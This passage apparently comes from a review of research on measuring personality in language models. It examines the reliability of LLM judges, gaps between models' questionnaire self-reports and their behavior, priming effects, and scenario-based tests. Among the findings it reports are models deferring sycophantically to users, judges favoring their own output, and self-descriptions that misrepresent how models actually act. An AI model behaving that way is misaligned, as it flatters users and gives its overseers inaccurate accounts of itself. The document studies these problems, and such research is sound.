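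The human raters also contributed to the mismatch. With just the seven largest LLM judges, the rank correlation with all eight people was .41. When Cong and colleagues also left out the crowd workers, it rose to .69. So the choice of human raters mattered more than removing the smallest judges. Even with only the experts, though, the two panels' rankings shared only about half of their variance (.69 squared).

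People and LLMs also had trouble with different cases. Cong and colleagues measured difficulty by how far the ratings of each summary on each dimension differed from the fitted model's predictions, and this measure correlated at only .15 between the human and LLM panels. Disagreement among LLM judges is therefore a poor guide to which cases people would find hard.

It may still be useful for deciding which cases to send to people. Features of the text, such as length, partly predicted which cases would be hard for the LLMs but easy for people. However, this method would miss cases in which all the judges make the same mistake, because those cases look easy. The judges were also small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and judging a summary is a different task from judging a personality.

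### What a reliability coefficient measures

A low reliability coefficient can be as misleading as a high one. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was known. The coefficient was KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items.

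For the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 was .5223 with the judge's verdicts and .5231 with the correct ones, so the low value does not show that the judge was poor. The judge was wrong on only 4.7 percent of the points. KR-20 was low mainly because an answer that included one point on its checklist was only slightly more likely to include another.

In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from .01 to .68 just by making the answers differ more in how many points they covered. The same effect explains part of the drop in agreement in the long ADHD conversations, where the personas became more alike. It also means almost any judge will look reliable in a study whose personas range from extremely introverted to extremely extraverted.

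Errors can raise KR-20 when they occur together in the same answers. The judge's errors tended to do this, so KR-20 averaged .52 instead of the .47 expected if the errors had been independent. A personality judge could also raise KR-20 by forming a good impression of an agent and then rating it as kind on every agreeableness item.

Zhu acknowledges that the near-identical values are partly a coincidence, and the study tested only one judge. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact match, because a coefficient from one judge with one prompt can't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4 percent of the missing points and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present, error rates that KR-20 can't measure.

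Zhu recommends reporting these two error rates, along with how much the rated cases vary and what the coefficient would be with correct verdicts. Researchers who don't have correct verdicts can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much its ratings change, but this tests only whether the judge is consistent. Nobody has correct verdicts on the agreeableness of a default model, so human ratings have to take their place.

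### Changing the judge, the order or the length

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax as judges. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs of responses, accuracy at picking the better response rose from .46 to .62 between the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3, but no step from one MiniMax release to the next made a significant difference on any dataset. When they added two judges from other companies, no judge was the best on all four datasets.

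If researchers change the LLM judge partway through a personality study, they can get different scores for the same text, and the newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. They would have to rerate the earlier text with the new judge before comparing results.

Some of the errors come from features that should be irrelevant. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32 percent of cases and the MiniMax models in 12 to 15 percent. When they padded responses with harmless filler text, their index of bias toward longer responses was .547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about .13 for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges were less biased, but all showed some bias.

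Length is a harder problem for personality ratings because it is sometimes relevant. Talkativeness is part of extraversion, so a judge should consider length when rating that trait. But a long reply shouldn't raise an agent's conscientiousness score just because it looks thorough. Researchers could check whether length is affecting the scores by comparing ratings of equal-length replies from agents with different assigned profiles.

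Judges may also prefer text they wrote themselves. Zhu cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own output. If every agent runs on the same model as the judge, this preference could make them all look too agreeable without changing their ranking. But if the agents run on different companies' models, the ones whose models are related to the judge could rank too high.

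Asking the same judge several times helps very little. Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from each judge and found that the errors correlated at .94 to .97 for the Qwen3 models and at .66 to .71 for the MiniMax models on the tricky pairs. If errors correlate at ρ, then *k* votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Five votes are worth 1.04 at a correlation of .95 and 1.33 at .69.

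The researchers' example of a jury that hardly improves, Qwen3 1.7B, isn't a fair test of whether votes are independent, because a judge that is right less than half the time wouldn't gain from independent votes either. Its accuracy went from .463 with one vote to .482 with five. Their predictions of jury accuracy are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of .078 on one dataset and .093 on another, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by .008 and .004. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes.

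### Judges of personality compared with people

Two studies checked how well an LLM judge recognizes personality traits in text. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features inside a small model that control its Big Five traits. They strengthened and weakened each candidate feature while the model answered questions such as how it would behave when someone needs help. A judge, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, then read the answers in order and decided whether they were coherent and showed a clear change in the trait.

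To test the judge, three psychologists reviewed the same 723 candidates and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge kept 286 features and the psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that the judge also kept. The judge therefore kept 75 percent of the features the psychologists accepted (103/138), which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that it is a useful aid. But the psychologists accepted only 36 percent of the features the judge kept (103/286), even though it had been prompted to reject a feature when unsure.

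The judge and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70 percent. A judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the psychologists on 81 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about .31 when calculated from these counts. Before their discussion, the psychologists' agreement with each other averaged .74 on a similar index for three raters.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* used GPT-4.1-mini only as a coarse filter, because the researchers considered an LLM judge's exact scores unreliable. The model placed each response on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, and the researchers kept only responses near the end that the prompt had asked for. Four people then read 100 of the responses without seeing the prompted trait or the model's score. They saw the intended trait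 in 79% of the responses that the filter had kept (precision), and the filter had kept 82% of the responses in which they saw that trait (recall).

This judge looks much better than the one in the feature study, but the difference comes mostly from the material.

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Implicit Personality Representations* |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that people accepted | .19 | about .63 |
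| Accepted cases that the judge kept (recall) | .75 | .82 |
| Rejected cases that the judge kept | .31 | .37 |
| Kept cases that people accepted (precision) | .36 | .79 |

The two judges made errors at similar rates. If GPT-4.1-mini had kept .82 of the good cases and .37 of the bad ones in a set where only 19 percent were good, its precision would have been about .34. A precision figure from one study therefore doesn't apply to another in which the trait is rarer.

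People also disagreed about these responses. Two annotators gave the same answer 76 percent of the time on average, and the judge agreed with them 73 percent of the time. Those are good rates for a three-way choice between one trait, its opposite and "hard to tell". But the annotators were colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers, and a finer scale might have revealed larger differences.

### Raters for open-ended answers

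*LMLPA* is an early attempt to combine a questionnaire with an outside rater. Its 44 questions adapt the Big Five Inventory to things a language model can do, such as "To what extent do you use exclamation points or express strong positive emotions?" The model must answer in one sentence that includes a word such as "often" or "rarely" and gives a reason. An AI rater then converts the sentence into a score from 1 to 5.

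With this method, the model no longer chooses from numbered options, but it still describes itself. If its answer includes a statement that it often uses exclamation marks, the rater scores that statement without checking whether the model uses them. A rater can therefore score the answers perfectly and still describe the model's behavior inaccurately.

Three people with a background in psychology scored 44 of GPT-4-Turbo's answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the AI rater, the single-rater ICC across all four raters was .829, which partly reflects agreement among the three people. GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated with theirs at .83 to .88. The frequency words probably made agreement easier than it would be for ordinary conversation.

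Reversing the rater's answer scale changed 6 of the 44 scores, whereas reversing the ordinary questionnaire's scale changed 16. The weighted kappas, which count large changes more heavily than small ones, were .877 for the rater and .401 for the questionnaire. However, the .877 covers only the rating step. When the researchers reversed the order of the frequency words in the model's instructions, the kappa for its answers was .730. The complete procedure is thus less stable than .877 suggests, though probably more stable than the questionnaire.

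For the remaining checks, GPT-4-Turbo answered as 250 personas and also rated the answers. The alphas for the five traits ranged from .87 to .94, but factor analysis produced four factors instead of five, and many conscientiousness items grouped with openness or neuroticism. The researchers suggest that some traits may be expressed in similar language. The rater's general impression of each persona could also blur the traits, and because the same model wrote and rated the answers, we can't tell which explanation is right.

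They also compared the scores with the trait levels assigned in the prompts. Scores generally rose and fell with the assigned levels but rarely reached the undesirable extremes. Personas assigned the lowest agreeableness mostly scored 2 or 3 instead of 1. The researchers attribute this to safeguards in the models being tested, but a lenient rater would produce the same result.

### Different developers, human samples and text measures

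Using raters from different developers reduces biases specific to one developer's models, including a preference for their own text. Suppose half of the shared bias in the earlier example is common to all language models and half is specific to each developer. With seven raters from seven developers, the correlation with the true trait rises from .66 to .73 but the reliability of their average falls from .875 to .81, so a researcher who chose the panel with the higher reliability would get less accurate ratings.

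Using raters from different developers doesn't remove biases that most models share. Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. The 17 judges in the summary study came from several developers, and their judgments still differed from people's.

Human ratings of a sample of cases can show how much bias remains, if the sample is large enough. If the LLM average correlates with human ratings at .66 in 20 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from .31 to .85. With 100 cases it runs from .53 to .76. The sample also has to resemble the rest of the data. In the first ADHD study it didn't, because the psychologists rated no conversations.

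Researchers can subtract the excess if LLM raters are uniformly too generous, or adjust for length if the raters favor long replies. But they can't use a sample of human ratings to correct a bias whose pattern nobody has identified, and human raters have biases of their own.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, a psychologist reviewed the features that the judge had kept. This removes features that the judge wrongly accepted but can't recover good ones that it rejected. In their test, the judge rejected 35 of the 138 features that the psychologists accepted.

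Measures calculated from text need no rater. A count of questions or apologies gives the same result every time and isn't biased toward any company's model. But someone has to decide what the count means, and a word count can't distinguish sincere apologies from sarcastic ones.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* tested a more elaborate text measure. The researchers fed the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters into Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and compared its activations with directions representing 385 traits. This gave each character a personality profile, which they correlated with the average ratings of people who knew the character. The median correlation was .33 across all traits and .40 for the 195 traits for which the model's representations were closest to people's.

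This method doesn't avoid model bias completely, because the researchers derived the directions from text that the model had written and the LLM judge had filtered. Each correlation is also calculated across the traits of one character, so it doesn't show how well the method ranks characters on a single trait. A standard profile that fit most characters moderately well could produce positive correlations without distinguishing one character from another.

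For about 7 percent of the characters, the method's ratings correlated negatively with people's ratings, often because the characters talk differently from how they act. The method rated Little John as cold and self-interested based on his blunt lines, while people who knew his story saw him as a warm companion.

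## Self-reports as predictors of behavior in psychological tasks

Counting a model's choices requires no raters, so it avoids the biases of LLM judges and the noise in human ratings, which *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used as its criterion. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues counted models' choices in tasks that psychologists had developed for people, and found that the models' answers to personality questionnaires hardly predicted those choices. In a follow-up, the same team found that more specific questions predict behavior better, but mainly while the model's answers are still in its context.

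### Steadier answers after instruction tuning

Han and colleagues first compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers asked each item 27 times, with three repetitions for each combination of three neutral system prompts (one empty) and three temperatures.

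The tuned models' answers varied less on every scale except agreeableness. The size of this drop is unclear, because the researchers report it as 40 to 45 percent in one place and 60 to 66 percent in another. The tuned models' answers also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism.

Among the tuned models, high self-regulation was associated with high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and with low neuroticism. Han and colleagues see this as a more coherent profile that mostly matches findings in people. But these are the desirable ends of the scales, so the pattern could arise if some runs gave more flattering answers than others.

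### The tasks

| Behavior | What the model does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, for example Black and White | How unevenly it assigns good and bad words, from −1 to 1 |
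| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then sees its answer and rates its confidence again | Gap between confidence and accuracy, and gap between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then sees it again with a user who favors the opposite answer | How often it switches to the user's answer |

Honesty has two measures, so there are five in total. "Honesty" overstates what these two measure, because a model could know exactly how often it is right and still mislead people.

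Han and colleagues used research on people to determine whether each trait should rise or fall with each measure, for nearly every pair. For example, agreeable people tend to take fewer risks and go along with others more.

### Few links and no consistent direction

Twelve tuned models did the tasks, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. For each model, the researchers tested whether runs with higher trait scores also had higher task scores. About 24 percent of these links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of the significant ones went in the same direction as in people. Calculated from the published percentages, that is about 44 of 85 significant links, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 63 percent.

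Chance alone would make about 5 percent of the links significant, so the self-reports probably had some relation to behavior. But its direction was unpredictable. Runs with higher self-reported agreeableness were significantly less sycophantic among the six small models but significantly more sycophantic among the six large ones.

Some large models did better. Counting all links between self-reports and behavior, significant or not, 64 percent went in the same direction as in humans for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance. With 12 models, at least one would reach that level by luck about a quarter of the time.

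In people, broad traits correlate only weakly with specific acts, rarely above .20. Correlations this weak can explain why so few links were significant, but not the directions of those links. If a trait and a task correlate at .20 within a model, a researcher with 27 runs will find a significant correlation only about 17 percent of the time, but about 99 percent of the significant results will have the correct sign. Even if the true correlation is .10, about 91 percent will.

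A better explanation is that the directions of the human associations come from comparing different people, while Han and colleagues compared runs of the same model that differed only in temperature, a short system prompt and chance. Such variation, like that between Peereboom and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-4, needn't follow the pattern of differences between people. Han and colleagues' study shows that a model's self-reports and behavior don't vary together across runs as they do across people. It leaves open whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable are also more sycophantic than other models.

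### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues also tried to change behavior with persona prompts, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They used logistic regression to test whether a model's scores predicted whether the persona was in the prompt. The coefficient, beta, shows how the odds that the persona was present change when a score rises by one standard deviation.

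Each standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (beta = 3.95, and *e*^3.95 ≈ 52), while each standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (beta = 0.03). A disciplined, goal-oriented persona similarly raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

These betas measure how well a score separates the two conditions, not how many points it changed. If a default model gives almost the same agreeableness score every time, even a small increase will separate the conditions well. For sycophancy, beta ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the persona. The largest value was significant (*p* < .001), so one wording may have made the models slightly more sycophantic.

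Sycophancy is also a narrow test of agreeableness. A compassionate character might disagree more gently without changing its verdict, but the task allows only "yes" or "no". Huang and Hadfi's observers recognized assigned agreeableness from conversation, so these prompts can affect how a model talks even if they don't affect its choices in this task. A persona's effect may be easier to see in choices about everyday scenarios.

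### Questions about a specific behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and the rest of the team asked whether broad traits had been the wrong thing to measure. They replaced the trait questions with questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991.

According to the theory of planned behavior, a person's intention to do something is the most direct predictor of whether they do it. The intention depends on their attitude (whether they think doing it would be good), the subjective norm (whether they feel others expect it) and perceived behavioral control (whether they think they can do it). A good questionnaire item specifies the action, its target, the context and the time. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2001 review in which people's intentions correlated with their behavior at about .47.

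One of their items for the card task begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently in the Columbia Card Task" and specifies the next 20 rounds. The closest item in the Big Five Inventory is probably a neuroticism item such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot", which doesn't mention cards, points or risk.

The card task had a loss-averse policy and a gain-seeking one, and the sycophancy task had one policy of independent judgment and one of deferring to the user when uncertain. The model rated 13 statements about one policy and then did the task, and the researchers scored how well its behavior matched that policy. They never asked it to be consistent. The 27 prompt settings and two policies gave about 54 observations for each model and task.

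The study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one condition, the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. In the other, they were in separate conversations with the same settings, so the model couldn't see its questionnaire answers during the task.

| Task | Big Five, same conversation | Planned Behavior, same conversation | Planned Behavior, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
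| Honesty | .07 | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .06 | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .06 | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.03 | −.59 | −.66 |

These are average correlations within a model. The Big Five column uses the better of two relevant traits. The other columns use attitude for honesty and intention for the rest.

Answers to the Planned Behavior questions had an average correlation of .40 with behavior in the same conversation, excluding implicit bias, which is close to the human figure. Big Five scores did not predict behavior. Three of their 88 correlations were significant, fewer than chance would typically produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

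In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive averages across all tasks, at .65 and .66. Qwen3 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

The average correlation of .53 for honesty also depends on a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others had .15 or less. The average uses Fisher's *z* transformation, which gives very high correlations extra influence. Without those three models, the same method gives about .16. For most of the models, there is little evidence that answers about confidence predict behavior in a separate conversation.

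### How a questionnaire affects the next task

If self-reports and behavior correlate within one conversation, a stable disposition may shape both, or questions about a policy may prime the model to follow it. Kocielnik and colleagues provide good evidence of priming because they also report how the models behaved without a questionnaire.

| Questionnaire before the task | Dilemmas on which the model deferred to the user | Cards turned over |
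|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgment, or loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

Questions about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards turned over, although this usually lowers the score. In a typical round, 2 of the 32 cards are bad, each good card earns 15 points, and a bad card erases the round's gains and subtracts another 75 points. The probability of turning over *k* cards without hitting a bad one is (32 − *k*)(31 − *k*) / (32 × 31). The expected score is highest at 7 cards, at about 34 points, whereas turning over 19 cards loses an average of 18 points. A model good at arithmetic could therefore choose about 7 cards whatever its attitude to risk, unless something in the conversation led it to choose a different number.

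The models deferred less on the dilemmas after every questionnaire, including the one about deferring, so they weren't simply adopting whichever policy the questions mentioned. Even a Big Five questionnaire unrelated to the task had a large effect. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering questions about oneself makes traits and values more prominent in the conversation, which influences the next answers.

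The models' answers to the sycophancy questionnaire were fairly consistent between the two conditions (correlation .59), but their behavior was not (correlation −.02). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 rarely deferred after a questionnaire but usually did without one. A developer who tested for sycophancy right after a questionnaire could conclude that these models rarely defer, when users would find that they usually do.

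Priming can't explain a correlation that persists in separate conversations, so honesty is the best candidate for a stable disposition. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this correlation to differences between models, saying that those that endorse well-calibrated confidence also adjust their confidence more reliably. But the correlation of .53 is an average of correlations within models, so it can't reflect differences between them. In their analysis of separate conversations, the coefficient for differences between models is −.07.

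### One comparison repeated many times

The correlations within a model also rest on less information than one would expect from 54 observations. On every task except the card task, the data form two clusters, one for each policy. Within a cluster, higher ratings aren't associated with a better match between policy and behavior.

Suppose a model rates independent judgment at 6 and deferring at 3, with little variation between runs. Its behavior scores 1.0 for matching the first policy and 0.4 for matching the second. The correlation over 54 observations is nearly 1, but it shows only that the model gives a higher rating to the policy it follows more closely. Another 54 runs would add almost no information.

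Counting each model once is therefore more realistic. In the same conversation, the correlation was positive for 10 of 11 models on honesty (one was only .02), 8 of 10 on sycophancy and 8 of 11 on the card task. Only the honesty result is significant by a sign test. The published interval of .37 to .43 around the average of .40 is much too narrow for predicting what would happen with other models.

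This also makes the comparison with the Big Five uneven, because the Big Five questionnaire doesn't mention a policy, so its scores can't differ between two policies. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and argue that specificity is what they wanted to test. That is reasonable, but apart from the card task, their results don't show that specific questions can predict finer differences in behavior.

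The Big Five scores were also very unreliable, which limited how well they could predict behavior. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire under the same settings in another conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at only .01 to .10, depending on the trait. If this is the reliability of the differences between settings, a trait with a reliability of .05 could correlate with perfectly measured behavior at no more than √.05 ≈ .22, unless random fluctuations in the answers carried over into the task.

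Kocielnik and colleagues reject unreliable measurement as the explanation, citing average alphas of .79 to .86, but those alphas come from a different condition, in which the models had personas. In that condition, repeated openness scores correlated at .61. Openness also correlated with the number of cards at .21 in the same conversation, compared with .13 for intention. This correlation with the number of cards was only one of several tested, and openness still didn't predict honesty, but it is a reason not to dismiss the Big Five entirely.

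### The inverted result for implicit bias

On the implicit bias task, the policies were unbiased sorting and fast, intuitive sorting. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the correlation of −.59 to mean that models with stronger intentions to be unbiased sort words in a more stereotyped way. They compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice but show it more, so they count the inverted result as agreement with theory.

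This affects one of their main figures, that 41 of 77 correlations (53 percent) were significant and agreed with theory. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations for implicit bias. Without them, the figure would be 33 of 77, or 43 percent. Elsewhere in the paper, the same negative correlations lower the four-task average to .25, and the average of .40 excludes them.

Almost any result on this task, whether positive, zero or negative, would have fitted the theory. Kocielnik and colleagues included the task as a control, because the theory covers only deliberate behavior and shouldn't predict automatic associations. They also note that people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation and sometimes a negative one.

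The scoring may also have produced the inversion. Suppose a model always sorts words with a stereotyped bias of .8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behavior then scores .8 for matching the intuitive policy and .2 for matching the unbiased policy. If the model rates its intention to be unbiased at 6 and to sort intuitively at 3, the higher rating goes with the worse match, and the correlation is negative. The model's bias never changed, so this correlation doesn't show that a stronger intention to be fair made it more biased.

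The data resemble this example. Bias scores from the two conditions correlated at .98, so the questionnaire had little effect on them. When the researchers used the raw bias scores and compared the two policies under the same settings, the correlation was .16 instead of −.59. The evidence supports the simpler finding that most of the models endorse unbiased sorting and then sort words in a stereotyped way. Han and colleagues reported similar mismatches between self-report and behavior.

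### Thirty personas

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 personas from a public collection because the small changes in settings might not have given the models a stable identity to express. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower, a TV show set designer and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians.

The personas made self-reports more repeatable. The correlation between conversations rose from .53 to .67 for intention and from .62 to .76 for attitude. But the self-reports didn't predict behavior in separate conversations any better. Their correlation with behavior rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, and it fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. None of the nine models that had lost their coherence regained it, and coherence weakened in the two that had kept it.

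Kocielnik and colleagues warn that a company could give its chatbots personas that describe themselves differently but make the same choices. The experiment is a fairly weak test of that, because most of the persona descriptions contain nothing about sycophancy, risk or confidence. For example, it's unclear whether a set designer should defer to users more than a discus thrower does. The personas also increased the spread of the Planned Behavior scores by only 12 to 27 percent, which wasn't statistically significant, so there were few differences in intention that could have led to differences in behavior.

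The agreeable and self-regulated personas in the first study were more relevant to the tasks, but they also had little effect. A stronger test would use personas that specify the behavior itself, such as one that trusts its own judgment and one that defers easily. If their deferral rates didn't differ in separate conversations, the warning would be much more convincing.

### Differences between models

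The human benchmarks of .20 for traits and .47 for intentions come from comparisons between people. The equivalent for language models would be a comparison between models, but the main results of Kocielnik and colleagues are correlations within each model. So their .40 isn't evidence that models match the human level, and the near-zero correlations for the Big Five aren't evidence that broad traits predict behavior less well in models than in people.

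In a further analysis, Kocielnik and colleagues separated variation between models from variation within them, and found that the Big Five predicted behavior better between models. Models that described themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards on average, as the researchers had predicted, with a standardized coefficient of .63 (*p* = .003). However, models that described themselves as more open were more biased, the opposite of what studies of people would suggest. The Planned Behavior scores, which predicted behavior much better within a model, had only one significant coefficient between models, .24 for intention on the card task.

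These results come from only 11 models, and the statistical method tends to understate uncertainty with so few. Researchers would need about 194 unrelated models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .20. The data are too limited to support Kocielnik and colleagues' suggestion that self-reports could help people choose between models.

Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they cost less than testing behavior, but for these tasks the difference is small. Kocielnik and colleagues spent about $200 on roughly 103,000 requests to the models, though two of the models were free. At that average price, asking a model all 52 dilemmas twice costs around 20 cents, so a developer can directly measure how often it defers to users on such questions.

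## Self-reports compared with choices in everyday scenarios

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether to confront a colleague or book a trip than to have it play a card game or sort words. Psychologists use situational judgment tests for such questions, in which the respondent reads about a concrete situation and says what to do. A language model can answer as if it were in the situation, or advise a user who is. Either way, it has to weigh one consideration against another, which it doesn't have to do to agree that one should think before acting.

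*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turns questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday scenarios. It compares how much a model agrees with a statement and what the model advises when that statement applies.

### From a statement to a scenario

The researchers collected statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. After they removed duplicates and filler, 260 remained.

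One questionnaire statement is "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes." This is ambiguous for a chatbot that gives advice. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, the chatbot could put itself in the user's shoes and recommend sleep, or in the friend's shoes and recommend helping. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore reworded the statement to say that the model advises people who are upset with someone to try to put themselves in that person's shoes. They dropped statements that couldn't be reworded this way, such as one about sweating when anxious, which left 155 statements.

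Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that supports the statement and one that opposes it. For the statement about shoes, a user who is furious with a flatmate might ask whether to consider the flatmate's side first or complain at once. In an actual scenario, written for a statement about being future-oriented, a user with some savings can either pay more into a retirement fund or take a year off to travel.

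Three people checked each scenario, and the researchers kept only those that all three approved. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers also paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, which raised the rejection rate from 8 to 87 percent.

The human reference answers came from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten people per scenario picked the action they thought was better overall. Their answers show what people would recommend, which may differ from what they would do.

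The 25 models ranged from the very small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and was told to write at most two sentences and recommend exactly one action. An LLM judge classified each reply by which of the two actions it recommended. The judge made no mistakes in the 100 replies that the researchers checked, so its error rate is probably below 4 percent. A model's behavioral score for a trait is the percentage of its replies that recommend the action expressing that trait.

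### Why cases that divide people are fairer

In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people recommended waiting. A model that also recommends waiting may have a cautious personality, or it may just have recognized the sensible answer. Grok 4 recommended booking the trip, which could reflect either impulsiveness or poor judgment.

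A model can truthfully claim that it usually recommends considering the other person's view and still advise against doing so when that view is harmful. This mismatch doesn't make the self-report wrong. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared self-reports with behavior only in scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on the better action.

Clear-cut cases can also distort the ranking of models. Suppose that 60 of 100 scenarios have a clearly better action, and that in 20 of those 60 the better action is the impulsive one. A capable model recommends the impulsive action in those 20. A weaker model that misjudges half of each kind recommends it in 30. If both models also recommend it in 10 of the 40 divided cases, their overall rates are 30 and 40 percent, and the weaker model looks more impulsive only because of its mistakes. This could plausibly happen, because the smaller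 models in the study often did only slightly better than chance at matching a clear human majority.

The filter is imperfect because ten people are a small sample. If 80 percent of the public preferred one action, the ten would still have a 12 percent chance of splitting closely enough for the scenario to count as divided.

A more serious problem is that the models answered consistently in scenarios that divided people. When people split about evenly, a model asked repeatedly usually chose the same action more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers pooled one answer from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83 percent. Developers may have trained their models to give similar advice, so models can share a standard answer in scenarios where people don't.

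### How well the self-reports predicted advice

The models rated their agreement with the 155 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. All of them scored below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the divided scenarios.

The self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked on a trait. A user who picked the model with the highest self-rated empathy wouldn't necessarily get the most empathetic advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably predict more advice consistent with it, and for several traits the relation was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret the negative trends as the lack of a dependable relation rather than a stable inverse one. When they included the scenarios with a clear majority, self-reports predicted behavior even worse.

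The results on ranking are stronger evidence against self-reports than the result on impulsiveness. A score of 4 on a questionnaire doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. If the scenarios made the impulsive option more attractive, every model's behavioral score would rise while its self-report stayed the same. People might show the same gap, since they too could agree that one should think before acting and then tell a friend to take a chance. The study has people's choices but not their self-reports, so it can't test this.

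Liu and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared 137 questionnaire items with 3,200 scenarios on 20 patterns of behavior, both scored from 0 to 100. The difference averaged 22.7 points and was largest, at 47.5 points, for rash action under negative emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices suggested. The study tested older open models, and both options in each scenario were written to sound equally sensible. Whether models seem to understate or overstate their impulsiveness may therefore depend on the models and on how researchers write the scenarios.

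Rankings avoid this problem because a more tempting scenario is more tempting for every model. But rankings are informative only if the models differ, and at 83 percent agreement, two of the ten models would disagree on at most about 31 percent of scenarios. With differences that small, even a fairly good self-report could get many ranks wrong. The comparisons within a single model don't depend on differences between models, and their results were no more favorable to self-reports.

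These results also bear on the objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier studies compared broad traits with unrelated tasks. Here each scenario came directly from the statement it tested, and the self-reports still predicted choices poorly. However, the statements were still general. For example, agreeing with a statement about considering other people's feelings doesn't specify how much those feelings should count against a night's sleep.

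*Measure what Matters* (2025) reports a much closer match between trait scores and choices in scenarios, but for models given personas, such as an authoritarian police officer who values procedure and an empathetic, reflective one. The persona prompt can shape both the scores and the choices, so this match isn't evidence about models without a persona.

### TRAIT and the stability of scenario answers

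Scenario answers can serve as a criterion only if they are reasonably stable. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, which introduced TRAIT in 2024 and was published in a conference volume in 2025, tested this for TRAIT. The test is based on 71 statements from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then used a large database of everyday situations to write five scenarios for each, for a total of 8,000 items.

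For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones. In the scenario, a user walks to clear their mind, but the walks become social instead of peaceful when they invite friends. The extraverted options are to keep the walks social or take a new friend to a mindfulness class, and the introverted options are to walk alone or find a quiet hobby. Two psychologists judged whether options in 200 sampled items indicated a high or low level of the trait, and they were right 97.5 percent of the time.

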